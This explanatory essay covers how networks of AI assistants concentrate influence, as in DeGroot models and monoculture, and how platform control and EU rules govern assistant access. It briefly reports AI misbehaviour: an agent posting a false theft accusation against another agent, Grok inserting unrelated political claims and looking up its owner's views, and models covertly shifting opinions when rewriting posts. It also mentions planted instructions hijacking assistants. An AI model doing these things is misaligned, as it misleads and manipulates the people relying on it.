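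One small incident did involve an agent that had nothing to do with the researchers. After Ash's post, another agent put Ash on a public list of "arrests" for stealing a password. The charge was false, because the password was fictional, the researcher who sent it had asked Ash to delete it, and the e-mail was still in the mailbox. The post later disappeared and probably did no harm. But if a clinic's agent checked a list like that before accepting bookings, it could turn Ruth's assistant away for something the assistant hadn't done, and it would look to Ruth as if the clinic had no appointments.

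## How can a few AI models come to shape most of the advice?

Most people's assistants might consult the same medical adviser about sore knees. If the adviser says that a knee like Ruth's takes twelve weeks to heal, the assistants will tell their users so, write it in care records and pass it on to other applications. This can happen without anyone planning it. One adviser can dominate a very large group of assistants if they give its answers a lot of weight and it gives very little weight to theirs.

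### One adviser and a million assistants

The statistician Morris DeGroot described a simple model of such groups in 1974. Each participant starts with an estimate. In every round, it replaces this with a weighted average of the others' estimates, usually including its own. The weights add up to 1 and never change. If p(t) is the list of estimates after t rounds and T is the table of weights, then

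p(t) = T p(t − 1)

If each participant's estimate can reach every other participant, at least indirectly, the group normally ends in agreement. The final estimate is a weighted average of the starting estimates, and a participant's weight in that average is called its *influence*.

Now let every assistant give half its weight to itself and half to one central adviser, while the adviser keeps 90% on itself and spreads 10% over the assistants. Call the adviser's influence s, which leaves 1 − s for all the assistants together. A participant's influence is the sum of the weights that others and itself give it, each multiplied by the influence of whoever gives it. For the adviser, this means

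s = 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s)

so s = 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. The number of assistants doesn't appear in the equation. A thousand assistants share the other 17%, and so would a million.

The table shows what happens if the assistants' estimates of the healing time average six weeks, the correct figure, and the adviser's first estimate is twelve.

| Round | Assistants' average (weeks) | Adviser (weeks) |
|---|---|---|
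| Start | 6.0 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 11.4 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 10.7 | 11.1 |
| Final | 11.0 | 11.0 |

The assistants had the right answer between them, but they moved five weeks towards the adviser and it moved only one week towards them.

In *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, Golub and Jackson (2010) worked out when a group like this finds the truth. They assume that the starting estimates are independent and right on average, though each contains some error. As the group grows, its final estimate approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential participant shrinks towards zero. Otherwise that participant's error never cancels out. In the example, the group's typical error is at least 83% of the adviser's, however many assistants join.

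Giving the adviser less weight may not help. If the assistants gave it only 1%, and it gave them 0.2%, its influence would still be 0.01/0.012, or 83%. The group would take longer to agree. Golub and Jackson also show that the speed of agreement does not indicate accuracy, so quick agreement among several applications should not reassure Ruth.

### Where real applications differ

Participants in DeGroot's model each get one piece of evidence, at the start, but real applications keep getting more. For example, when a physiotherapist examines Ruth's knee, the result can correct the twelve-week estimate if it reaches the adviser. In *Learning from Neighbors about a Changing State*, Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2018) study participants who receive new evidence about something that keeps changing. DeGroot's rule is less naive than it looks, because even fully rational participants can end up using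 fixed weighted sums of their neighbours' estimates.

An assistant also may not average the answers it receives. It should accept the insurer's answer about what Ruth's policy covers, for example. It could also learn to give less weight to an adviser that is often wrong, as the e-mail agents of 1994 did, whereas the weights in the model are fixed. The adviser's influence may also be justified. If it has learned from thousands of scans and the assistants are guessing, Ruth is better off when it dominates. Golub and Jackson make the same exception for leaders who know much more than everyone else. The 83% is therefore best read as a warning about what happens when an adviser with that much influence is wrong.

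The way the adviser learns in the model is also unrealistic. A large AI model doesn't revise its estimates after every conversation, but its developer may later train it on text that people wrote with its help. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds this loop to DeGroot's model. The AI forms each answer by taking a weighted average of people's current beliefs and its own previous answer. People then combine that answer with what they hear from one another. Each person belongs to either a majority or a minority group and mostly talks to others in the same group.

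If the AI updates slowly enough, some choices of training weights make people's beliefs more accurate across the whole range of social networks and habits of use in the model. Almost none do if it updates quickly, because the AI then learns mostly from beliefs it has just influenced.

The AI's effect on accuracy also depends on how much weight each group gets in training. When the majority is twice as large as the minority, and so holds two thirds of the information, giving it more than 80% of the training weight makes people's beliefs less accurate than they would be without the AI. The harm grows as the groups become more separate. If people rely on the AI only a little, giving the minority extra weight helps when the groups are moderately separate, but can do harm when they mix freely or hardly mix at all. These are mathematical results, not measurements of real users.

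### What can go wrong when everyone uses the same good algorithm?

A shared adviser can make things worse even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this for two firms that each hire one person. *Monoculture*, a farming term for growing a single crop, here means that everyone relies on one algorithm.

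In a small example of this result, two clinics choose from the same three physiotherapists, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either clinic. The clinics hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each clinic can make its own ranking or use an algorithm that gives both clinics the same one. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order multiplies the ranking's probability by 0.5 if a clinic makes it and by 0.46 if the algorithm does. The best candidate therefore comes first 57% of the time in a clinic's own ranking and 60% of the time in the algorithm's.

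The table gives the average value of the physiotherapist a clinic gets.

| This clinic uses | Other clinic makes its own ranking | Other clinic uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| The algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each clinic gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other clinic does. But when both use it, each gets 61.8, which is less than the 62.1 they would get if neither did. When they share a ranking, whoever hires second must take the next name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice, whereas a clinic with its own ranking would assess the remaining candidates afresh. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two fairly natural conditions, however accurate the human judges are, there is always a more accurate algorithm that has this effect.

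The loss in this example is only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in another model of hiring, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that model. Lower average quality is probably not the best reason to worry about shared algorithms.

A better reason is how the mistakes are distributed. Say Ruth, a good tenant, applies for flats from five landlords, and each landlord's screening software wrongly rejects 20% of good tenants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five reject her is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five use the same model and it gives them the same answer, the chance is one in five. Good tenants get an average of one wrong rejection each in both cases, so someone who checked only the average would miss that, in the second case, a fifth of them can't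 rent any of the five flats. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention this danger, although their theorem is about something else.

The same can happen with advice. If two health apps that run on the same model wrongly tell Ruth that her knee needs no examination, she may stop seeking advice because she believes she has had two opinions.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

People also ask AI applications for ideas, where there is no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25 of those models. Each model answered each request 50 times. Software then turned each reply into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and compared the lists to score how similar the replies were, with identical replies scoring 1.

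In 79% of cases, a model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between two different models, the average similarity was 0.71 to 0.82, and some replies matched word for word. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These scores are difficult to interpret, because any two answers to the same request have something in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that between 20% and 32% of pairs of replies scored above 0.8 even when they answered the same request with different ideas. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains. But nobody asked people the same questions, so the scores can't show that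 models are less varied than human writers.

Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 newer models 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the replies compared time to a river. The figure was 90.2% in replies that Jiang's team had collected from 43 other models. Many people would say "river" too, but someone who wanted a less common metaphor would be unlikely to get one by asking a second AI the same question. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the models' answers may vary more on the others.

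Giving many people the same advice is harmless when it only leads them to use the same dull metaphor, but it does more harm when they compete for the same thing. If thousands of assistants suggest the same quiet village for a summer holiday, it will soon be crowded.

### When AI chooses what AI has written

Assistants also read descriptions of products and services and decide which to recommend. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, showed language models two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by an AI, and asked which product to choose. When GPT-4 had written the AI version, GPT-4 chose it 87% to 88% of the time. One of Mistral's models chose GPT-4's version 95% to 96% of the time, so the models weren't simply preferring their own work. The smallest model showed little preference.

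Research assistants who didn't know which descriptions GPT-4 had written chose them only 28% of the time, so GPT-4's descriptions probably weren't simply better. For summaries of scientific papers, people preferred GPT-4's version 60% of the time, so its quality may partly explain why the models preferred it too.

The human comparison was small, and all the models are now old. Some models strongly tended to pick whichever product came first. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, which keeps this tendency from favouring either human or AI text but can hide how strongly the models prefer AI text.

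If current assistants share the preference, a good clinic whose receptionist wrote its description could lose patients to a worse one that used a chatbot. Laurito and colleagues compare the price of using a chatbot to a tax on taking part in the market. Clinics would have a reason to pay it, and their descriptions would start to sound alike. This preference would then affect how clinics describe themselves to everyone, including people who never use an assistant.

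### Small changes to what people say

An assistant can also influence opinions when it rewrites a message. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, and told them to preserve the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts. For example, they tended to make posts more favourable to gun control and less favourable to atheism. Models from different companies mostly shifted opinions in the same direction, so switching to another company's model might not avoid the bias.

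When an AI slightly alters one post, the effect is small, but people respond to what they read, and the AI then alters their responses too. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by scoring opinions from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). An AI edit moves each opinion part of the way towards a fixed value, as if everyone had an extra neighbour whose opinion never changed.

Take a population in which everyone starts at 0.5. Each person gives 20% of the weight to their original opinion and 80% to what they read from others. Each edit moves an opinion a tenth of the way towards 0.8, so a post at 0.5 comes out at 0.53. The population settles at x, where

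x = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (0.9x + 0.1 × 0.8)

This gives x ≈ 0.586. An edit that moves one post by 0.03 therefore moves everyone's opinion by almost three times as much. The result depends on how stubborn people are. If they gave 80% of the weight to their original opinions, they would settle at about 0.507.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that AI can change people's behaviour. It reports that AI was more persuasive than debate champions, and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The AI in that study was trying to persuade people, which an assistant looking for a physiotherapist usually isn't. But a company that wanted its assistant to favour one chain of clinics could probably make it convincing.

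### What happened with Grok

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers questions on his social network, X. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said somebody had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. The company then published the instructions.

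One edit changed the answers a great many people received from Grok. They noticed quickly because the replies were so out of place. They would have had more trouble noticing an instruction that made Grok slightly favor one side of an argument they had raised themselves.

In July 2025, users found that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on contested subjects, such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI said the model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and had then looked up what the company or Musk thought to align itself with them. If that is right, an owner's views can affect a model's advice even when nobody has told the model to follow them.

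Users could see those searches on the screen. If Ruth's assistant had consulted Grok and passed on only the conclusion, she would not have known whose opinion it was based on.

This kind of influence is easier to find when a product's instructions are public. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined "Explain this post", a feature on X in which Grok adds context to a post. They followed the implementation that X had published and tested it on posts about abortion. Grok's context supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, and they traced the difference to one guideline in the published instructions.

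### When several AI products stop at once

Applications that use unrelated models can still depend on the same supplier. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare made ChatGPT, Claude and X unavailable to many people for about three hours. Cloudflare said that a database change had doubled the size of a file used to detect bots, and that the software reading it failed because the file was too big. There was nothing wrong with the models, but somebody who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both.

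How much harm a shared supplier does depends on how people use the applications. Suppose two assistants are each unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together for about 53 minutes a year. If every failure comes from one shared supplier, both are down together for more than three and a half days a year.

But Ruth's errand needs her assistant, her health app, the insurer's agent and the clinic's agent all to work. If each is down 1% of the time independently, the errand is impossible 3.9% of the time. If they always fail together, it is impossible only 1% of the time. Sharing a supplier can therefore make a chain of applications more reliable, even though it makes backups less useful.

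An outage is at least obvious. Ruth can ring the clinic, unless it has decided that it no longer needs a receptionist.

### How links could spread influence out

The same mathematics shows that spreading trust among more advisers can help. If the assistants in the first example split their trust equally among five advisers, each adviser has about 17% of the influence, instead of one having 83%. If the advisers' errors are independent, the typical error they contribute together falls from 83% to 37% of a single adviser's typical error. Golub and Jackson conclude that a large society can reach the truth if it has many segments with different leaders and some connections between them.

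Specialised advisers do even better in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. When two AIs replace the single one, and each learns about one topic from the group that knows it at first hand, beliefs about both topics are more accurate than with no AI. Replacing these two with one general AI makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate. The result depends on trust in each specialist being highest in the group that knows its subject, which won't always be true. Acemoglu and colleagues leave to future work the case of several competing general AIs, which is closer to the present market.

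Links between applications could make this arrangement practical, because they let Ruth's assistant consult several specialised advisers instead of asking one chatbot everything. This is probably the best argument that a network of AI applications will make advice more varied.

This works only if the advisers differ. Rival models make many of the same mistakes, so the fall from 83% to 37% is too optimistic for them. Personalised answers may not help much either. In Nautilus' *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* (2025), an AI ethicist suspects that chatbots lead people with similar personalities to similar conclusions while making each feel that the discovery is their own. Her evidence includes chat transcripts that worried users sent her, which she acknowledges may not be typical.

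Competition lets people leave an assistant they distrust, and some presumably left Grok. But they have to notice the problem first, and be able to choose another assistant on their phone. A company that fears losing users has a reason to avoid scandals, but less reason to remove a bias that its rivals share and nobody complains about.

Assistants can get more variety from the models they already use. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made replies more diverse. Ruth's assistant could ask for five different explanations for a sore knee, instead of asking five applications for the most likely one. This would take little effort and might turn up a possibility that all five applications would have left out. It wouldn't tell her which explanation was right, so she would still need someone to examine the knee.

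## Who decides which AI applications may connect?

Ruth hears that another company's assistant is better at finding clinics, and installs it on her Android phone. It answers her questions about knees at least as well as Gemini, Google's own assistant. But it can't operate the clinic's app for her, or start when she calls it from across the kitchen, because Google keeps those abilities almost entirely for Gemini. Google has therefore largely decided which assistant can use the clinic's app for her, even though she can install any she likes.

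### Four points of control

An outside assistant may need the cooperation of four owners. The operating system determines which software can read the screen, use other apps or run in the background. The *default assistant*, which opens when Ruth holds down the home button or speaks to the phone, chooses which advisers to consult. The app or website that receives a request can accept or reject it. If the assistant finds advisers through a directory, the directory's owner decides which ones to list and in what order.

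Each owner can refuse a connection, charge for it, make it worse or favour its own service. The table gives invented examples.

| Point of control | Refuse | Charge | Degrade | Favour its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Block a rival from the calendar | Demand a fee for background access | Ask for the same permission every day | Reserve the home button |
| Default assistant | Never consult a certain health app | Take a commission from advisers | Pass on half the question | Ask its maker's health app first |
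| App or website | Block all agents | Bill for each message | Show agents fewer free slots | Give its own chatbot the best slots |
| Directory | Leave a clinic out | Sell the top place | Show an out-of-date description | List its partners first |

Users notice when a platform refuses to let an assistant connect, but if they have to approve the same permission every morning, they may conclude that the new assistant is annoying. The economist Scott Morton (2026) points out in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a paper for the think tank Bruegel, that platforms have used warnings and permission requests to defeat earlier attempts to give users a choice.

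Being the default assistant can bring privileges as well as attention. Android allows only one default assistant at a time, and Google has tied access to AppSearch, a store of data from the phone's apps, to that role. A rival can't use AppSearch while Gemini is the default. Defaults also mattered in web search, where a US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly, partly by paying Apple about 36% of search revenue to be the default on its devices. Rivals lost the searches they needed to improve their products.

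A directory could have even more influence over agents than a page of search results has over people. Most models in the simulated restaurant market contacted only a few businesses. If Ruth's agent did the same, a directory that decided which three clinics to list first would come close to choosing her physiotherapist. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a European Union law, forbids the largest platforms to rank their own services more favourably than competitors'. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that in July the European Commission, which enforces the law, fined Google a total of €890 million in two cases, one about favouring its own services in search.

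### What Google has to open

The DMA calls these platforms *gatekeepers* because businesses depend on them to reach users. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the same operating system features that its own services use. On 16 July 2026 the Commission adopted a binding decision on how this requirement applies to AI on Android.

About 60% of European mobile users have an Android device, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The Commission argues that Google uses these devices to distribute Gemini while withholding the features that would make other assistants equally useful. Scott Morton adds that most people use only one phone, so an AI company that can't work properly on it can't reach them. Google could also learn from its users' conversations, and an early lead might become permanent. She accepts that competition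 between AI companies is arguably stronger now than it was when Google began signing exclusive deals in search. But she argues for acting early because regulators spent more than a decade trying to undo Google's dominance in search, largely without success.

The decision covers 11 features in four groups. For five of them, Google may require certification before it lets a rival in.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Certification? |
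|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Home button or navigation handle | Open on top of whatever the user is looking at | No |
| Invocation | Always-on hotword | Wake when the user calls it, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to stored app data | Search several apps' data in one place | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer a flight number during a call, unprompted | Yes |
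| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Call functions in other apps, such as "schedule a meeting" | Yes |
| Actions | Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Built-in models | Use Google's on-device models on equal terms | No |
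| Resources | Its own models | Install and run its own model on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google has to offer these features on other manufacturers' Android phones as well as its own, and can't require a company to win the default role first. When Google improves one of these features for Gemini, it must give rivals the improvement at the same time. Rivals will be able to reach apps including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Messages.

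Users decide which assistants to install and which features each may use. An assistant can use an app's stored data and functions only if the app has also chosen to share them. For screen automation, the Commission mentions only the user's consent, so a dispute could arise if an app's owner objects to an outside assistant tapping buttons in the app.

Google must make the changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once, so that someone could call one for cooking and another for work. The April 2026 draft would have required most of the changes by January 2027. The decision applies only in the European Union, so a patient in Dublin would benefit, but Ruth, who pays in pounds, would benefit only if Google made the same changes elsewhere.

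### Who certifies the competitors?

Google appealed against the decision on 29 September. Its senior director for competition, Oliver Bethell, said it would "weaken vital security protections on Android", as News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (2026) reports. The company says Android is already open. Bethell's warning of "irreversible harm" to privacy concerned a separate order to share search data. According to Macfarlanes, Google has also asked the EU's General Court for interim relief, which could delay the changes while the court considers the case.

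The security objection has some merit because an assistant with screen automation can do a great deal on a phone, and a planted instruction could turn that power against its user. Gemini has the same power and reads the same web pages, so the danger is a reason to demand good security from every assistant, including Google's. It would justify excluding rivals only if they were less secure than Gemini.

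Certification is meant to separate safe rivals from unsafe ones. Google must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must start accepting applications. Each assessment must finish within four weeks, so a company that applies on the first day should know by the end of May whether it can use the features when they arrive.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that this arrangement gives control back to Google. The five restricted features let an assistant understand a user's situation and act on it, so they are the most valuable to a competitor. Google writes the detailed conditions and approves any outside body that certifies assistants against them. It can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of severe and immediate harm to users, but the decision doesn't define how strong the evidence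 must be. One condition is that an assistant should be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder to check than whether a function returns the right data.

The Commission was stricter with Apple in a March 2025 decision about connecting other companies' devices to iPhones. It wrote that a gatekeeper can't choose who benefits from Article 6(7), and can't exclude others merely because it doesn't trust them, since nobody else can verify trust. According to the commentary, the most likely explanation for the change is that the Commission regards AI agents as riskier than connected devices. That would be a sensible reason to treat them differently, but it doesn't explain why the company with the most to lose from competition should write the test.

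The final decision also makes Google harder to monitor. The draft would have required it to supply public versions of all its progress reports. Google now has to supply one for its final report on each feature, and for the other reports only when the Commission asks. The final text also often requires a result where the draft required a specific programming interface. Outsiders can test an interface themselves, but the Commission has to judge a result by comparing how well a rival's assistant and Gemini work in practice.

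Commenting on the draft, Scott Morton was less concerned about eligibility conditions, which she saw as a way to limit access to companies that behave responsibly. The deadlines, the involvement of independent certifiers and the ban on additional commercial conditions should prevent the crudest forms of obstruction. A vague security standard could still do a lot of damage, because Google could meet the deadlines and reject an application for reasons that a small company couldn't afford to contest. When the draft terms appear in February, a good first check will be whether Gemini would have to meet them too.

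### Why European iPhones don't have the new Siri

Apple has so far kept the new Siri off iPhones and iPads in the EU, although it has been available there on Macs since September. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple blames the DMA. It says that once Siri AI launched, the Commission would make Apple give any assistant nearly unlimited access to the phone, including the power to read messages and make purchases without the user's continuing supervision.

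Apple offered a compromise called the Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants would access the same features as Siri. It proposed introducing this gradually over 18 months while Siri AI went on sale, and says the Commission refused. A Commission spokesman gave a different account, saying that Apple had sought an exemption and that the delay was "Apple's and Apple's only", according to The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU*.

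An intermediary could be good engineering because it would let the phone check each request before carrying it out. The timetable was less attractive to rivals because Siri would have had features up to a year and a half before they did, and people who got used to Siri in that time might not have switched later.

The Pixel Envy post *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* objects that Apple is willing to launch Siri AI on the Mac, where other companies' software already has much more freedom. That weakens the claim that the assistant is too dangerous to release alongside less restricted rivals. Apple could reply that people buy iPhones partly because the phones are more tightly controlled than Macs.

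Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* that Tim Cook, then speaking for Apple, held a video call with the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June. The call didn't end the dispute. The German report *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* says that a test version of iOS 27.3 lets all developers connect their apps to Siri AI, but doesn't give other assistants the same access to the iPhone. Apple still hasn't given a date for a European launch.

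The new Siri also depends on Google. In January 2026 the two companies announced that Apple would build its models on Gemini technology, reportedly for about $1 billion a year. Scott Morton wants the Commission to investigate the deal, because Google could end up supplying the AI on both iPhones and Android phones. She also thinks it undermines Apple's privacy argument, since Apple has already let an outside company's AI in. That goes too far, because a model that Apple runs inside its own system is different from an assistant that sends the user's messages to another company's servers. She is more convincing when she argues that Apple can't escape its legal duties to rivals by building Siri on someone else's model.

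Apple seems to have prepared for other models too. TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) describes an unannounced system called Extensions, which a programmer known as pdfu found in iOS 27 and the matching Mac software. One part lets a user choose an outside model, such as Claude, from Siri's menu. In a demonstration, Claude interpreted a request for a reminder and passed it back to Siri, which created the reminder. A second part replaces the model on Apple's servers that processes Siri's requests. According to the German report *Siri-Unterbau*, the outside model in this case, GPT-5.6, received Siri's planning instructions and a list of tools and could start actions on the device. The results it got back could include personal data.

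When iOS 27 came out in mid-September, Extensions was still unavailable to users, and Siri's menu offered only ChatGPT. TechSpot expects the DMA to force Apple to switch the system on. But Article 6(7) concerns equal access to the phone for rival assistants, and Extensions keeps Siri between those assistants and the user. Users could change the AI that answers, but Apple would still decide which actions that AI could take.

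### Three doors that closed

The owner of an app can also keep assistants out. Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for business customers, and regulators feared that the change excluded other companies' general-purpose chatbots and left users with only Meta's own. Meta then offered to let rivals back in for a fee. The Commission found the fee too high for competitors to sustain, and on 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore access while it investigates (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta had five days to comply (Stan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp AI rival access in 5 days*). The order lasts until June 2029 or the end of the investigation.

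Meta said it would appeal, complaining that OpenAI and other huge companies would get for free a product that ordinary European businesses pay for. The complaint has some merit, because carrying a chatbot's messages costs money. But even a small-looking fee can shut a rival out. At a hypothetical price of 5p a message, a chatbot with a million users who each exchange ten messages a day would owe Meta £500,000 a day. The Commission has since published its full decision. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fees had restored real access.

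In the United States, Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an AI agent that can shop for its user. Amazon objected that the agent entered customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI. Perplexity replied that an agent working for a customer should have the same permissions as the customer. In March 2026 a federal judge provisionally sided with Amazon, reasoning that permission from a customer was not the same as permission from Amazon. An appeals court then temporarily suspended her order.

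The dispute matters for any errand that an assistant has to finish on someone else's website. If Amazon's argument prevails, the clinic could block Ruth's assistant from its site even if she had given it her password. A clinic may have honest reasons for this, such as stopping agents that reserve ten slots and use one. A shop that sells advertising has another reason, because an agent that goes straight to the cheapest kettle skips the sponsored ones.

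A similar dispute arose in China in December 2025, when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a preview of an assistant on a ZTE phone. The assistant operated apps by reading the screen and tapping, much as Android's screen automation does. WeChat began logging out some of the assistant's users, and other large apps, including Alipay and Taobao, also resisted it. ByteDance then disabled the assistant's use of WeChat and restricted what it could do in financial apps. WeChat later linked to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers through A2A. Under that arrangement, WeChat chooses what an assistant may do, whereas ByteDance's assistant had tried to use whatever was on the screen.

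A phone maker's permission isn't enough for an assistant to use an app. When the Android decision takes effect, a rival assistant may be able to open a shopping app and press its buttons, but the shop may still log the customer out.

### Does opening the phone make it less safe?

Each new assistant with access to messages and apps gives thieves another possible way in. Suppose every assistant has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes all its users. If everyone uses the same assistant, everyone has a 1% chance of being exposed together. If ten assistants divide the users equally, the chance of at least one breach rises to 9.6%, but each breach exposes only a tenth of the people. In both cases, an average of 1% of users are exposed per year.

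By this calculation, more choice raises the average risk if the new assistants are less secure than the old one, or if people give access to several at once. Someone who keeps three has about a 3% chance of exposure each year. Open access also attracts fraudsters who publish an assistant to get the permissions, and a closed phone keeps almost all of them out. Certification works better against fraud than against weak security, because a company's history and ownership are easier to check than a model's resistance to deceptive emails.

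The Commission relies on consent for much of the rest. Ruth can decide that a new assistant is worth the risk and let it read her messages. But nobody will ask for the consent of her sister, who wrote half of them. Consent also works badly when a request, such as "access to your apps' data", covers more than anyone can picture.

The harm from a closed phone is harder to see, because it keeps some assistants from being built and some prices from falling. If Google and Apple alone decide which assistants work well, they also influence which advisers people consult, and a bias in their decisions could affect most phone owners at once. This makes a strong case for opening the phone, provided that each permission is narrow and the user can revoke it. The case is weakest for screen automation, which gives an assistant many powers to do one job. Letting an assistant book an appointment through the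 calendar's "schedule a meeting" function is safer than letting it operate every app on the phone.

Europeans are already waiting longer for AI products because of the dispute. Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reports that Siri AI, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant dots have all launched in the United States but largely not in the EU. Scott Morton predicts that in the long run, guaranteed access to Android phones will instead attract AI companies and investors to Europe. Nobody can test her prediction before August 2027, and the delays don't settle the question either, since a company may hold back a product because the law makes it unsafe to release or because disappointed customers put pressure on lawmakers.

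### Open protocols and home-run assistants

Ruth's assistant doesn't always need the phone maker's help. With an open protocol such as A2A, it can contact the clinic's agent over the internet, and the clinic doesn't have to build a separate connection for each brand of assistant. That makes it easier to switch assistants, because the new one can contact the same clinics. It also lets a small company offer its health adviser to everyone without first making a deal with Apple or Google.

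A protocol such as A2A doesn't oblige anyone to answer. A clinic's agent can understand an assistant's request and still reject it because the assistant isn't on an approved list. A2A also doesn't give assistants access to the data stored on a phone or to its home button, which the maker of the operating system still controls.

A self-hosted assistant such as OpenClaw avoids more of these controls, because no phone maker could remove it from Ruth's laptop. But she would have to keep it secure herself. She would also probably text it through WhatsApp, so Meta's terms would matter to her again. Its browser could visit Amazon, but Amazon would object to it as it did to Perplexity's. If the clinic had no website, or one that blocked agents, the assistant on her laptop would be no more useful than one on her phone.

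Open protocols could even make directories of agents a more important point of control. A2A has no global directory, so as the number of agents grows, assistants will need somebody's list to find the good ones. The companies best placed to compile it already run search engines, app stores and cloud services. A clinic could then publish an accurate description of itself at the standard address and still get no bookings, because the list that most assistants use ranks it low.

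## How can the links be made safer, and who answers for the harm?

Suppose Ruth decides to pay for a session herself and tells her assistant to book a physiotherapist by Friday for no more than £70. The clinic's agent passes the search for a slot to another company's scheduling service. Her request now involves the assistant's maker, the clinic, the scheduling company and her bank, and none of them can see or stop all of it.

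Better behaviour by each agent would help, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares relying on it to relying on driver training to make roads safe. Roads also have traffic lights and speed cameras, which work whoever is driving. The paper calls the equivalent for agents *agent infrastructure*, meaning shared systems outside the agents that shape how they affect others. The table lists five such measures in the order they would apply to Ruth's request.

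| Measure | Failure it addresses | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and signed cards | An impostor poses as the clinic, or nobody can find an agent's owner | A2A has signed cards; registries of owners are proposals |
| Limited permissions | A thief or a fooled agent can do everything Ruth can | In use for single services; proposed for chains of agents |
| Records that cross companies | Nobody can tell where a false claim came from | Companies keep their own logs; joining them up is a proposal |
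| Spending and message limits | Agents get into loops, flood a clinic or overspend | In use for cards and websites; proposed for groups of agents |
| Stopping and reversal | A mistake stands after somebody notices it | In use for card payments; proposed for most other actions |

### Who is asking?

Version 1.0 of A2A lets a clinic sign its agent's card with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If a fraudster changes the card's address for receiving tasks, the signature will no longer match. But a thief who copies the secret key can sign as the clinic. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) points out that a key doesn't guarantee who operates an agent or that its code is unchanged. Its prototype adds a biometric check on the operator and a mathematical proof of which program ran. The proof would expose a swapped program, but the right program could still give bad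 advice.

The clinic also needs to know that somebody will answer for Ruth's assistant. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe an August 2026 workshop proposal under which an agent would register with a third party and receive an identifier that works like a number plate. The clinic could confirm that a responsible person exists without learning who that person is. If the agent reserved ten slots and used none, the clinic could ask the registry to trace its owner.

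The clinic would decide how much to check. It might ignore identity when an agent asks about the lift, require an identifier for a booking, and ask what the agent is authorized to do before accepting a large payment. The registry would also have to track copies, because an agent can be copied a thousand times in seconds. Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start with existing standards and without new laws, though they describe the infrastructure as early-stage.

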